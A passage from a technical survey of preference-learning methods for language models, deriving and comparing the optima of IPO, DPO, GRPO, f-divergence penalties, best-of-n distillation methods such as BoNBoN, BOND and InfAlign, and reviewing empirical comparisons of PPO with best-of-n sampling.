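*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that the target is relative to the reference model. The toy reference model writes A four times as often as D, a difference of 1.39 in log-probability. At β = 0.5, the target lead of 1 for D is smaller than that difference, so a policy can have zero loss on a comparison that D won and still write A about 1.5 times as often as D.

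The IPO optimum also depends on the mix of comparisons in the data. Suppose that annotators follow the toy rewards and that both responses in every pair come from π_ref. The average chances of winning are then 0.309 for A, 0.508 for B, 0.699 for C and 0.841 for D, and the IPO optimum gives D a lead of 0.143/β over C. If the data contained only comparisons between C and D, the lead would be 0.231/β, however many comparisons there were. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) derives a formula for the IPO optimum that separates the effect of how pairs are sampled from the effect of the reference model. DPO's optimum does not depend on the mix if Bradley-Terry holds exactly and the comparisons link all the responses.

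### IPO and best-of-n

IPO is also the method most closely related to best-of-n. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) writes its reward as the average probability that a response beats one from the reference model. Suppose that preferences are consistent, so that the response with the higher reward always wins. Without ties, this average is the rank score Q_x(y), and the IPO objective becomes

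win rate − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The optimum therefore has the highest possible win rate for its divergence, and best-of-n comes within a percentage point of that win rate. IPO with β = 0.203 has the same divergence as best-of-4. For larger n, the β that matches best-of-n is close to 1/(n + 1).

IPO's objective should therefore come closer than DPO's to training a policy that behaves like best-of-n, assuming that annotators agree with each other about every pair. In the toy case, the average chance of winning ranges from 0.2 to 0.95 with such annotators, but only from 0.309 to 0.841 with the less consistent Bradley-Terry annotators above.

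### Other divergences

One can also replace the KL penalty. An f-divergence averages a convex function f of the probability ratio t = π(y)/π_ref(y) over the reference model's responses. The usual penalty has f(t) = t log t. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero, with a constant λ that makes the probabilities add up to 1, gives

β · f′( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) = r(y) − λ.

For the usual penalty, this is the formula for the tilted distribution. For KL(π_ref ‖ π), which researchers call forward KL, f(t) = −log t and the solution is

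π(y) = π_ref(y) · β / (λ − r(y)),

as *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) also states. For the chi-squared (χ²) divergence, f(t) = (t − 1)². The ratio is then 1 + (r(y) − λ)/(2β), or zero where this expression is negative.

The next table shows the toy policies under each penalty, with β set so that the average reward is always 2.084.

| Penalty | A | B | C | D | KL(π ‖ π_ref) |
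|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(π ‖ π_ref) | 0.085 | 0.173 | 0.314 | 0.427 | 0.536 |
| Forward KL | 0.141 | 0.153 | 0.186 | 0.519 | 0.593 |
| χ² | 0 | 0.250 | 0.417 | 0.334 | 0.662 |

Forward KL becomes infinite if the policy drops any response that the reference model can write, so A keeps a substantial probability. To reach the same average reward, the policy has to make D more than five times as likely. The χ² penalty grows steeply for large increases in probability, so under it the policy makes D only 3.3 times as likely and drops A altogether. Its probabilities for B, C and D are close to those of best-of-4, which are 0.215, 0.416 and 0.344.

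Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to DPO. The constant λ cancels between two responses just as log Z did, so the only change to the DPO loss is to replace the logarithm with f′. The substitution works only if every response keeps some probability at the optimum. With a pure χ² penalty, the equation fails for responses such as A.

Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023) instead fix the target distribution π* and vary the f-divergence that measures how far the policy is from it. If the network can represent π*, every f-divergence has its minimum at π*. If it cannot, minimising KL(π ‖ π*) mainly keeps the policy from producing responses that are rare under π*, while minimising KL(π* ‖ π) mainly keeps it from missing responses that π* produces.

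The objective can also use more than one reference model. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* solves the case where the penalty is a weighted sum of KL divergences from several models. The optimum is again a tilted distribution, but the weighted geometric mean of the models' probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1, replaces π_ref.

### GRPO and the scale of rewards

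The AI company DeepSeek introduced GRPO in 2024 to train a model on mathematics. It samples a group of responses to each prompt and scores response i with

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

GRPO uses the average reward of a group of responses to the same prompt in place of PPO's value function, so it does not need that extra network. Subtracting the average shifts every response's reward by the same constant and leaves the optimum unchanged, but dividing by the standard deviation gives each prompt its own effective KL penalty. With large groups and an exact KL penalty, training can converge only to a tilted distribution with β · s in place of β, where s is the standard deviation of the reward for that prompt under the trained policy.

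For the toy prompt at β = 1, this is the RLHF optimum for β = 0.947, so the scaling hardly matters. It matters a great deal for a prompt with rewards of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Ordinary RLHF at β = 1 moves the policy only 0.005 nats on that prompt, but GRPO moves it about 0.59 nats on both prompts. GRPO ignores the scale of a prompt's rewards, as best-of-n does, but it still takes account of their relative spacing, which best-of-n ignores.

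If a wrong answer earns a reward of 0 and a right one earns 1, the scaled gap between them is 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of right answers. The gap is 2 when half the answers are right and about 10 when 1% are. Prompts that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves therefore carry extra weight whenever a group contains both outcomes. A group whose answers all have the same reward provides no training signal.

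### Win rate as the basic objective

ΨPO leaves the choice of Ψ open, so one might look for a principle for choosing it. In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) ask which measures of a policy follow from preference data alone. They set two requirements. First, for a fixed prompt, policy response and opponent response, the measure must rise with the probability that people prefer the policy's response. Second, for a mixture of prompts, policies or opponents, the measure must equal the average of its values for each component, weighted by how often each occurs.

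They prove that the only measures that qualify are averages of h( P(y preferred to y′) ) for some increasing function h. The second requirement makes any measure a weighted sum over single comparisons, and the first determines how to score each comparison. The measure is the ordinary win rate if h is the identity, and the average reward minus a constant if h is the logit and preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model.

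Adding a KL penalty gives the ΨPO objective with h as Ψ. The theorem therefore supports this family of objectives but gives no reason to prefer RLHF or IPO within it. Zhang and Ranganath also show that under Bradley-Terry and without a penalty, every h has the same optimum, so the choice of h matters only with the penalty, when it determines how much divergence from the reference policy a given improvement justifies.

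The averaging requirement also rules out any measure that depends on several responses together, such as the variety across repeated samples that Christiano wanted to reward. Win rate is the natural measure for someone who has only pairwise preferences and cares about one response at a time.

Zhang and Ranganath's strongest practical point concerns DPO. Its optimum maximises a regularised win rate under the usual assumptions, but a lower DPO loss does not have to mean a higher win rate. The toy case provides an example. Suppose that the data compare only C and D, and that people choose D 73.1% of the time. At β = 1, the loss is lowest for any policy that writes D 1.36 times as often as C. The RLHF optimum does so, but so does this policy:

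| Policy | A | B | C | D | DPO loss | Average reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.693 | 1.00 | 50% |
| RLHF optimum | 0.085 | 0.173 | 0.314 | 0.427 | 0.582 | 2.08 | 77% |
| Another DPO optimum | 0.926 | 0 | 0.031 | 0.043 | 0.582 | 0.19 | 25% |

The last policy improves on the reference model's loss as much as possible, but its responses are much worse. This happens because the data do not cover A and B, and the loss depends only on the ratio of C to D. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes the same criticism of IPO, whose loss controls the ratio of two responses' probabilities but not the probability of either. Reinforcement learning samples from the policy, so a reward model that scored A correctly would quickly expose the problem.

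Fresh samples do not remove the mismatch entirely. Zhang and Ranganath show that even when the comparisons are between the policy's current responses, the DPO loss is not an average of any fixed function of the preference probability. They recommend choosing among saved versions of a DPO model by win rate instead of by loss.

They also analyse ordinary supervised training on the winners of comparisons between two samples from the same model. The trained model's ideal win rate over the original is 0.5 plus twice the variance, across responses, of the average chance of winning. With consistent preferences and no ties, the variance is 1/12 and the win rate is two-thirds, the same as for best-of-2. In the toy case with Bradley-Terry annotators, the win rate is only 57%.

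Zhang and Ranganath's experiments did not confirm the theoretical advantage of optimising win rate directly. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model from Pythia, an open family of language models, on two preference datasets. They relabelled the data with a judge model and used the same judge for evaluation, so the true preferences were known. They ran PPO with three choices of h, four values of β and three ways of estimating the preferences.

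Win rates over the starting model ranged from 34% to 70%, and no choice of h was best throughout. On one of the datasets, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, the standard RLHF objective reached 55% to 70% with a learned reward model, but only 42% to 55% when the judge's own preferences replaced the reward model. Lower values of β, which should allow higher win rates, often gave lower ones.

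The final training loss predicted the win rate better than h, β or the accuracy of the preference estimates did. Zhang and Ranganath conclude that successful optimisation mattered more than the choice of objective. The evidence comes from one small model and one implementation of PPO, so better tuning might change the ranking. Still, the experiments clearly show that methods with excellent optima can end training far from them.

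### Online and offline training

Offline training, such as DPO, uses a fixed set of preference comparisons, whereas online training generates new responses from the policy and labels them with a reward model. Online training has done better in most studies that compare the two, although Zhang and Ranganath's results suggest that simple offline methods might be the better choice. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) examine why online training usually does better.

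Under ideal conditions, fitting a reward model and then applying reinforcement learning provably gives the same policy as DPO. Suppose that the available reward models are exactly those that can be written as the log-ratio between a policy the network can represent and π_ref. Fitting a reward model is then the same problem as fitting a policy by DPO. Reinforcement learning turns the fitted reward into its tilted distribution, which is the DPO policy. The result requires exact optimisation and a network that can represent the optimal policies, but it holds for any dataset.

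By the theorem, the two approaches have the same optima. With data on C and D alone, these include both the good policy and the bad one in the table above. Which optimum a training run reaches depends on how the network generalises to responses outside the data.

To test the theorem, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. Both approaches used the DPO loss, the same settings, the same human comparisons and the same starting model. For online training, they drew 25 summaries of each post, ranked them with a reward model, and used the best and the worst as a new comparison. GPT-4o judged the results against human-written summaries on 600 posts. The later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, a submission to the 2026 ICLR conference, gives these win rates, averaged over three training runs:

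| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes through the data | 52.2% | – |
| Online DPO, from the supervised model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, from the offline DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Online training had a win rate about six percentage points higher with the same number of updates, and it improved a finished DPO model without any new human judgements. With 600 posts, the standard error of a single run's win rate is about two points, so the main gap is unlikely to be noise. The advantage doesn't depend on GPT-4o's judgements either. Swamy and colleagues also calculated the likelihood of the human comparisons minus a KL penalty, and online training improved that too.

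They tested several explanations:

- **New samples carry extra information.** The reward model labels them, and it learned from the same comparisons, so they cannot add anything about human preferences.
- **Online training stays closer to the reference model.** This probably contributes, since an offline loss cannot limit the probability of responses missing from the data. But earlier work found that adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO did not close the gap.
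- **More samples make optimisation easier.** Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training raised the win rate only from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model, and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger.
- **Reward models benefit more from varied data.** With a narrower dataset, drawn only from the supervised model and labelled by GPT-4o, a round of online training still raised the DPO model from 56.8% to 65.2%.
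- **Reward models generalise better.** Swamy and colleagues did find this, but considered it a fact in need of an explanation.

Methods with the same optimum can learn different things, as the evidence on generalisation shows most directly. A DPO policy is also a reward model, because its log-ratios rank responses. On held-out human comparisons, the 1.4-billion-parameter DPO model had a likelihood of 0.526, against 0.593 for an ordinary reward model of the same size trained on the same data. Ordinary reward models also selected better responses in best-of-n with up to 25 samples.

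Swamy and colleagues favor the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model has to learn only what makes a complete response good, whereas a policy's probability for the next token must also reflect the rewards of all the continuations that might follow. If neural networks learn simple functions from less data, the reward model will be more accurate, and reinforcement learning then turns it into a policy. The two-stage method effectively searches only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO searches all policies.

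Several results fit this account. A 1.4-billion-parameter reward model selected summaries from a 6.9-billion-parameter policy almost as well as a reward model of the policy's size. When Swamy and colleagues cut the summaries to two words, which makes writing about as simple as judging, online training raised the DPO model's win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. They also replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference summary that the model could not see. This makes judging as hard as writing, and online training scored 0.352, no better than offline DPO's 0.354.

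These tests do not fully isolate the explanation. A fixed dataset covers two-word summaries better than ordinary ones because there are far fewer possible two-word summaries, so an explanation based on coverage would also predict a smaller gap. With ROUGE-L, the reward model may have been too inaccurate to help, because it had to predict the wording of a hidden text. The experiments also covered only short summaries by small models. Swamy and colleagues predict a larger gap on tasks that need longer planning, such as multi-turn conversations, but did not test this.

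## Training a model to reproduce best-of-n, or to be used with it

Best-of-n needs n samples for every query, so several groups have looked for ways to do the extra sampling once, during training. Suppose a developer draws 64 responses to each of 100,000 training prompts. Generating and scoring them takes as much compute as answering 100,000 queries with best-of-64. If the model learns to write the kind of response that best-of-64 would select, every later query needs only one sample and no reward model, but the developer has to train again to change n or the reward model.

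### Imitating the winners

The simplest method is rejection-sampling fine-tuning:

1. Draw n responses to each training prompt from π_ref.
2. Keep the one with the highest reward.
3. Train the model to predict these winners token by token, as in ordinary supervised training.

The loss for a winner y is −log π(y). Averaged over many winners, it equals KL(π^(n) ‖ π) plus a constant, so with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the loss is lowest when π equals the best-of-n distribution π^(n). Dong and colleagues used this approach in their 2023 method RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning), and Meta used it in several rounds for its Llama 2 chat models.

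Training on winners alone has worked poorly in experiments. Gui and colleagues found only a marginal improvement over the reference model. In *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) trained models this way to write positive film reviews, trying 16 values of n from 10 to 600. The models moved too far from the reference model for the reward they gained.

The weak training signal probably explains much of this. Before training, the loss on best-of-8 winners exceeds its minimum by the divergence of best-of-8 from π_ref, 1.2 nats per response. If a 100-token response has about one nat of unpredictability per token, about 1% of the loss reflects selection. The rest comes from the winners' particular wording, and a model that memorises some of it moves away from π_ref without getting better. The method also discards the n − 1 losing responses, which would show what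 the winner did better.

### BoNBoN: the best and the worst response

Gui and colleagues therefore also keep the worst of the n responses. Their method, BoNBoN, uses the formula for best-of-n to calculate how far training should separate the best response from the worst.

When individual responses are improbable, best-of-n multiplies the probability of a response by n · Q_x^(n−1). Relative to π_ref, the best response in a batch should therefore gain on the worst by

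(n − 1) · [ log Q_x(best) − log Q_x(worst) ]

in log-probability. The average of log Q_x is −1/n for the best of n draws and −(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) for the worst. The average lead is therefore

(n − 1) · ( 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1) ).

This value is 1 for n = 2, 5.5 for n = 4 and 18.15 for n = 8. BoNBoN uses it instead of 1/(2β) as the target in IPO's squared loss, so the developer doesn't need to choose β.

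As in IPO, this loss controls only the ratio of the two responses' probabilities, so training can make both less likely. Gui and colleagues found that the lost probability tended to go to very long responses. BoNBoN therefore adds the supervised loss on the winner, weighted so that the two losses contribute about equally.

Gui and colleagues describe best-of-n as the minimiser of both parts, but this is not exactly true for the squared loss, because the target is only an average and the lead should vary from pair to pair. At n = 2, best-of-2 has an expected squared loss of 1, the same as the untrained model. Setting the derivative to zero gives the true minimiser, π_ref · exp(2Q_x) / Z, which has a loss of 1/3. The two policies are still similar. The minimiser has a win rate of 65.7% at 0.15 nats, compared with 66.7% at 0.19 nats for best-of-2.

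Gui and colleagues trained 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues and on summaries of Reddit posts. They compared BoNBoN with DPO and IPO, each at several values of β, on both the original comparisons and best-and-worst-of-8 pairs. BoNBoN had the highest win rates for a given KL divergence and a given response length. DPO and IPO could reach similar win rates only with much larger changes, such as responses nearly twice as long. In the dialogue task, the BoNBoN model for n = 8 won about 85% of comparisons, close to the theoretical 88.9% for best-of-8 sampling.

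The same public reward model selected the training responses and evaluated the results. The experiment therefore shows that the model learned that reward model's preferences, which is the goal of distillation, but not that people would rate the answers as highly. BoNBoN did much worse when Amini and colleagues ran it on film reviews and summaries.

### Variational best-of-n: reinforcement learning on the rank

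Best-of-n is the exact optimum of an RLHF objective with reward (n − 1) log Q_x and a KL weight of 1, so reinforcement learning can train towards it. Amini and colleagues do this by minimising KL(π ‖ π^(n)), the opposite direction from supervised training on winners. They call the method variational best-of-n, after variational inference. Training runs as follows:

1. Before training, draw M responses to each prompt from π_ref and store their rewards.
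2. Let the current policy write a response, and estimate its rank score as the share of stored rewards below its own.
3. Use n − 1 times the logarithm of this share as the reward, subtract the KL penalty, and update the policy with PPO.

n appears only as a multiplier in the reward, so training towards best-of-512 needs no more samples than training towards best-of-4. Supervised training on the winning responses needs 128 times as many samples for best-of-512 as for best-of-4. The simplified reward ignores the chance of drawing the same response twice, but models trained with it performed about as well as those trained on the exact best-of-n probability.

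The method needs fairly accurate ranks. Amini and colleagues detected no difference between estimates from 250 and 600 samples on 5,000 prompts. But their test measures the largest gap between two estimated rank curves, and the logarithm is most sensitive at the lowest ranks, where even small gaps matter. If a response is truly at the 1st percentile, there is a 13% chance that none of 200 stored responses scores lower, and the logarithm is then minus infinity. For the summarisation task, they fitted a smooth curve to the estimates. In a separate check at n = 10, as few as 32 samples per prompt gave competitive results, and the preparation took ten minutes on a single GPU.

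The film-review experiment used a sentiment classifier as the reward for training a GPT-2 model, and varied n or β to get about 33 runs per method. The runs that no other run beat on both reward and divergence formed the Pareto front.

| Method | Share of the front for win rate against KL | Share of the front for average reward against KL |
|---|---|---|
| Variational best-of-n | 50% | 50% |
| DPO | 42% | 10% |
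| PPO on the original reward | 4% | 33% |
| BoNBoN | 4% | 7% |

PPO did better on average reward and DPO on win rate, while variational best-of-n did well on both. These shares don't show how large the differences were, and a method can miss the front by a tiny margin. Actual best-of-n did better than all four.

The summarisation task used a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and a separate, larger reward model for evaluation. Variational best-of-n at n = 100 clearly beat PPO at sampling temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5, which favour the model's likelier tokens. At 0.75 and 1, the two performed about equally. Sampling at temperature 1 leaves the trained distribution unchanged, so variational best-of-n had an advantage only when lower temperatures sharpened that distribution. Amini and colleagues trained only on posts about relationships, but the methods ranked the same on other topics.

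### BOND: two divergences at once

Supervised training on best-of-n winners minimises the forward divergence, KL(π^(n) ‖ π), and variational best-of-n minimises the backward divergence, KL(π ‖ π^(n)). The two give different results because a real network cannot represent best-of-n exactly. The forward divergence tends to produce policies that spread too widely, and the backward divergence can make a policy collapse onto a few responses. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2025) minimises a weighted average of the two, known as the Jeffreys divergence. Each update combines a supervised step on a best-of-n winner with a reinforcement learning step on the rank of the policy's own response.

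They tested this on summaries of news articles, with a T5 language model, a reward for factual consistency, and 16 samples per prompt to estimate the ranks. For n = 4, 8 and 16, training on an equal mixture of the forward and backward divergences reduced both, which training on either one alone did not. The mixture's responses ranked about as high as those from purely backward training and higher than those from purely forward training. At n = 8, a network that predicted the rank directly worked about as well as the 16 samples, which could reduce the sampling needed for large sets of prompts.

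### Repeating a small best-of-n

A large n makes distillation harder. Supervised training needs n samples for each winner, and the factor Q_x^(n−1) magnifies any error in the estimated ranks. BOND avoids both problems by distilling best-of-n with a small n several times.

Let the first round end exactly at best-of-n. A response from the new policy scores no higher than y with probability Q_x(y)^n, because all n original draws must do so. If we draw m responses from this policy and keep the best, the result scores no higher than y with probability

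( Q_x(y)^n )^m = Q_x(y)^(nm),

which is the formula for best-of-nm from π_ref. So k rounds of best-of-n equal best-of-n^k. In the toy case, best-of-2 returns A with probability 0.4² = 0.16. A second round returns it with probability 0.16² = 0.0256, the same as best-of-4. The identity is exact for discrete responses too.

Ten perfect rounds of best-of-2 therefore reproduce best-of-1,024, using only two samples per prompt in each round. If each round amounted to only best-of-1.8, ten rounds would reach about best-of-357.

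Repetition also removes the fixed cap on how much more likely a response can become. One round of best-of-2 can at most double a response's probability, but 20 rounds can multiply it by up to about a million. The developer has to decide when to stop, as with PPO without a penalty.

Sessa and colleagues tested repeated BOND on the news summaries with rounds of best-of-2 and best-of-4, resetting the reference model to the current policy every 1,000 steps. Ordinary BOND with n = 4, 8 or 16 eventually stopped improving, sooner for smaller n. The repeated version kept improving, with essentially the same trade-off between rank and KL divergence as ordinary BOND.

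Their practical algorithm, J-BOND, updates the reference model continuously. This moving reference model is called the anchor. For each prompt, the algorithm draws one response from the policy and two from the anchor, then does the following:

1. Make the better of the two anchor responses more likely.
2. Give the policy's response a reward of −log 16 if it scores below both anchor responses, and 0 otherwise, with a KL penalty towards the anchor.
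3. Move the anchor's weights a small fraction of the way, such as 2%, towards the policy's.

With the number 16, the expected value of this crude reward equals log Q_x at the median. A median response loses to both anchor samples a quarter of the time, so its expected reward is −¼ log 16 = log 0.5. The two are also close at the 10th percentile, where the expected reward is −2.25 and log Q_x is −2.30. At the 1st percentile they are −2.72 and −4.61, so the crude reward penalizes the response much too little.

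Sessa and colleagues trained Gemma models with 7 billion parameters and compared J-BOND with REINFORCE, a simpler relative of PPO that needs no value function, at four values of β. At a given KL divergence, J-BOND had a higher reward than REINFORCE at all four values. The researchers also tested the best saved versions on other tasks. The first three rows below are average scores from a Gemini model that compared answers on a scale from −1.5 to 1.5, and the rest are public benchmark scores.

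| Test | REINFORCE | J-BOND |
|---|---|---|
| Against Mistral 7B v1 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Against Mistral 7B v2 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Against Mixtral 8x7B | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 26.6 | 31.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 45.4 | 54.2 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 26.8 | 28 |
| Big Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 53.3 | 54.1 |

The differences in answer quality are small, and the table gives no error margins. The large gain on GSM8K is less likely to be noise, but it could come from either less damage to existing skills or better use of the reward.

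J-BOND also had a better trade-off than variational best-of-n for n from 4 to 512. But Sessa and colleagues ran that method with their own two-sample reward, because storing hundreds of responses for each of millions of prompts was impractical. The comparison supports using a moving anchor and both divergences when samples are scarce, but doesn't test variational best-of-n as Amini and colleagues designed it.

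### When the lower average is better

So far the aim has been a model that needs only one sample. Sometimes a developer plans to keep sampling n times after training, for example because a program can check the answers. In that case, training for the average response can produce a model poorly suited to best-of-n.

One possible policy for the toy prompt always returns C (reward 2). Another returns A (reward 0) or D (reward 3) with equal probability.

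| Samples | Always C | A or D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 2.81 |

The second policy has the lower average, but its best-of-n result is better whenever n is at least two. Its failures have little effect because selection removes them, while additional samples don't improve the first policy's result.

Always returning D would beat both, so variety has no value if the model can learn which response scores highest. Variety helps when the model can't tell in advance which response will score highest (for instance, which of two proof strategies will work), or when a KL penalty keeps the policy from concentrating on the best responses.

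### Max@k and pass@k

A direct remedy is to train the model to maximize the expected reward of the best of k samples, known as max@k. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, max@k equals pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Chow and colleagues called training for the selection procedure "inference-aware fine-tuning". Work in 2025 and 2026 has used max@k and pass@k as training objectives.

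For a problem that the model solves with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Its derivative with respect to p is

k · (1 − p)^(k−1).

Training on pass@k is therefore like ordinary training with each problem weighted by this factor. At k = 8, a problem with p = 0.05 has a weight of 5.6 and a problem with p = 0.5 has a weight of 0.06, so the harder problem counts about 90 times as much. For any single problem, both objectives are still highest at p = 1. The weights matter because the same network has to solve all the problems, and improving on one can make it worse at another.

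For general rewards, one can draw a group of k responses and credit each with how much it raises the group's maximum. If the rewards are 0, 1, 1 and 3, the last response gets a credit of 2 and the others get nothing. Standard training compares each reward with the group average, 1.25, so it would discourage the two responses that scored 1. If two responses tie for the highest reward, neither gets credit under max@k, because removing one leaves the maximum unchanged. This objective therefore favours varied attempts without a separate measure of variety, much as Christiano suggested.

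A model trained this way may do worse when a user asks for just one answer. Pass@k also assumes that a reliable check will pick out the correct attempt.

### InfAlign: rewards suited to later selection

*InfAlign* optimises a win rate instead of an average reward. Its objective is the probability that the best of n samples from the trained policy beats the best of n from π_ref, minus β times the KL divergence of the policy itself from π_ref. The optimum is again a tilted distribution, but with a different reward.

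To find this reward, write u for a response's rank score under π_ref and F(u) for the share of the trained policy's responses that rank no higher. Raising one sample slightly above u changes the outcome only if the policy's other n − 1 samples rank lower and the opponent's best sample lies right at u. Any of the n samples can be the one that matters, so the reward must rise with rank at the rate

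n · F(u)^(n−1) · n · u^(n−1).

For n = 1, this rate is 1 everywhere and the reward is the rank score, as in IPO. For n = 4 at the start of training, F(u) = u and the rate is 16u⁶. The next table compares this with 3 log Q_x, the reward that reproduces best-of-4 in a single sample. Only the pattern within each row matters, since β sets the overall scale.

| Increase in reward per unit of rank | 1st percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Top |
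|---|---|---|---|---|
| To reproduce best-of-4 | 300 | 6 | 3.3 | 3 |
| To prepare for best-of-4 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 8.5 | 16 |

The two purposes call for nearly opposite rewards. A model that gives a single answer has to avoid poor responses, but one used with best-of-n can be trained mainly to produce excellent ones, because the selection step discards poor responses.

For example, a policy that perfectly reproduces best-of-4 has a divergence of 0.636 nats from π_ref and a win rate of 80% against it with single samples. If we instead compare the best of four samples from each model, this amounts to best-of-16 against best-of-4, and the win rate is still 80%. Another policy with the same divergence draws from the top tenth of π_ref's responses 55% of the time and from the rest otherwise. Its win rate is only 73% with single samples but 86% with four from each model.

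F changes during training, so the exact reward and the optimal policy depend on each other. One can compute both by updating them in turn until they are consistent with each other. *InfAlign* shows that the result for best-of-n depends on neither the language model nor the reward model if responses are continuous, so a small simulation is enough to compute it. In these simulations, the simple function exp(10u) did almost as well as the exact reward for n = 4.

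The practical method has three steps:

1. Draw 100 responses from π_ref for each training prompt, and replace every reward by the share of these responses that it beats, with ties counted as half.
2. Apply a function such as exp(10u) to this share.
3. Train with PPO and the usual KL penalty.

The first step has the same weakness at the top of the scale that variational best-of-n has at the bottom. With a hundred samples, it can't distinguish between responses in the top 1%, where the reward rises fastest.

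*InfAlign* tested the method on PaLM-2 S, a Google language model, using Anthropic's dialogues and Reddit summaries. A larger model served as judge, and its choices matched human comparisons 76% to 78% of the time. At n = 4 and comparable KL divergence, the method's best-of-n win rate was up to 3% higher than the best competitor's on helpfulness and up to 8% higher on summarisation. The competitors were PPO on the original reward, IPO, BoNBoN and BOND. On helpfulness, exp(5u) worked better for n = 2 and exp(10u) for n = 4, as expected from the simulations. Both beat the competitors at n = 2, 4 and 32, so a developer doesn't need to know the exact n in advance.

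The same approach can protect against a user who repeats a harmful request and keeps the worst answer. If a model gives a harmful answer 5% of the time, four attempts produce at least one harmful answer 19% of the time. For this case, the reward should rise fastest at the lowest ranks, and *InfAlign* used −exp(−10u), where u is the rank. When the two models' worst-of-4 answers were compared on Anthropic's harmlessness data, this raised the win rate by up to 5% over the best competing method.

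## Measured comparisons of reinforcement learning and best-of-n

### Early results, 2020 to 2023

The formulas for the two methods describe ideal policies. Comparing what developers get in practice requires optimising against the same reward model with both methods and having people, or a more trusted model, evaluate the results.

Stiennon and colleagues compared PPO with best-of-n on summaries in 2020. They raised the average reward of best-of-n by increasing n, and that of PPO by lowering the KL penalty coefficient β. At the same average reward, people judged the two sets of summaries to be of similar quality, but the PPO policies had a larger KL divergence from the starting model. An appendix mentions this result without the data. PPO could also move much further from the starting model. One PPO policy reached a divergence of about 250 nats, for which best-of-n would need about 10¹⁰⁹ samples.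 Under such heavy optimisation, people preferred the summaries that the reward model scored lower.

In *WebGPT*, a year later, best-of-n did better than reinforcement learning. People preferred the best of 64 answers from a 175-billion-parameter model to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time. When the model was trained by reinforcement learning against the same reward model, people preferred its answers to the original's only 58% of the time. Nobody compared the two methods directly, but if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula, these figures imply that best-of-64 would beat the reinforcement learning model about 61% of the time. The 68% is also far below the 98.5% that best-of-64 achieves when the reward model's scores decide the winner.

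*WebGPT* offers several possible reasons for the difference. Best-of-64 uses more computation per answer, and its 64 attempts can visit many more websites, which helps when search results are unpredictable. The reward model was trained mainly on answers from the imitation-trained model and from best-of-n, so it may have been less reliable at scoring answers from the model trained with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also needs careful tuning, unlike best-of-n. Combining the two methods gave little benefit over best-of-n alone, perhaps because reinforcement learning had made the model's attempts less varied.

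PPO did best in the next comparison, *AlpacaFarm* (2023). Dubois, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 10,000 demonstrations and collected human comparisons of answers to another 10,000 instructions. They then asked people to compare each method's answers to 805 test instructions with answers from Davinci003, an OpenAI model.

| Method | Preferred to Davinci003 by people |
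|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 44.3% |
| Supervised training on best-of-n winners | 45.7% |
| Best-of-n | 50.7% |
| PPO | 55.1% |

PPO's lead over best-of-n is 4.4 points, but each figure has a standard error of about 1.7, so the lead could be partly luck. The comparison was also uneven. Dubois and colleagues sampled from the PPO model at a temperature of 0.7 but drew the best-of-n candidates at 1.0, because selection benefits from variety. Both methods made answers longer, from an average of 278 characters to 570 for best-of-16 and 637 for PPO, and annotators preferred the longer of two answers 62% of the time. The value of n is unclear, since the paper labels the human result best-of-1,024 in one table and best-of-16 in another.

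Dubois and colleagues also found that the choice of annotator can reverse the ranking of PPO and best-of-n. With human labels, answers improved and then got worse as n increased or PPO training continued. When a single GPT-4 prompt supplied the labels and judged the results, this decline disappeared and best-of-1,024 looked much better than PPO. The GPT-4 annotator was far more consistent than people, which probably made its preferences easier for a reward model to learn.

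None of these studies settles which method is better. Each compares best-of-n at a few values of n with a few reinforcement learning runs, and a run that stops too early or too late can perform worse than best-of-n with a well-chosen n. A fair comparison needs to measure both methods across the full range from light to heavy optimisation, which would take more human judgements than most projects can collect.

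### A gold reward model in place of people

To measure whole curves, Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a reward model in 2022. Their gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, which trained GPT-3 to follow instructions. They treated its scores as the true reward. The experiment had four steps:

1. Let a fine-tuned GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters write pairs of responses to a broad range of instructions.
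2. Label 100,000 pairs by marking the response with the higher gold score as the preferred one, and set aside 10% for testing.
3. Train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the other 90,000.
4. Optimise each proxy with best-of-n or PPO, and record the gold score at each stage.

All scores were shifted so that the starting policy averaged zero, and the gold scores were scaled to a variance of one. PPO used an explicit KL penalty in only one experiment.

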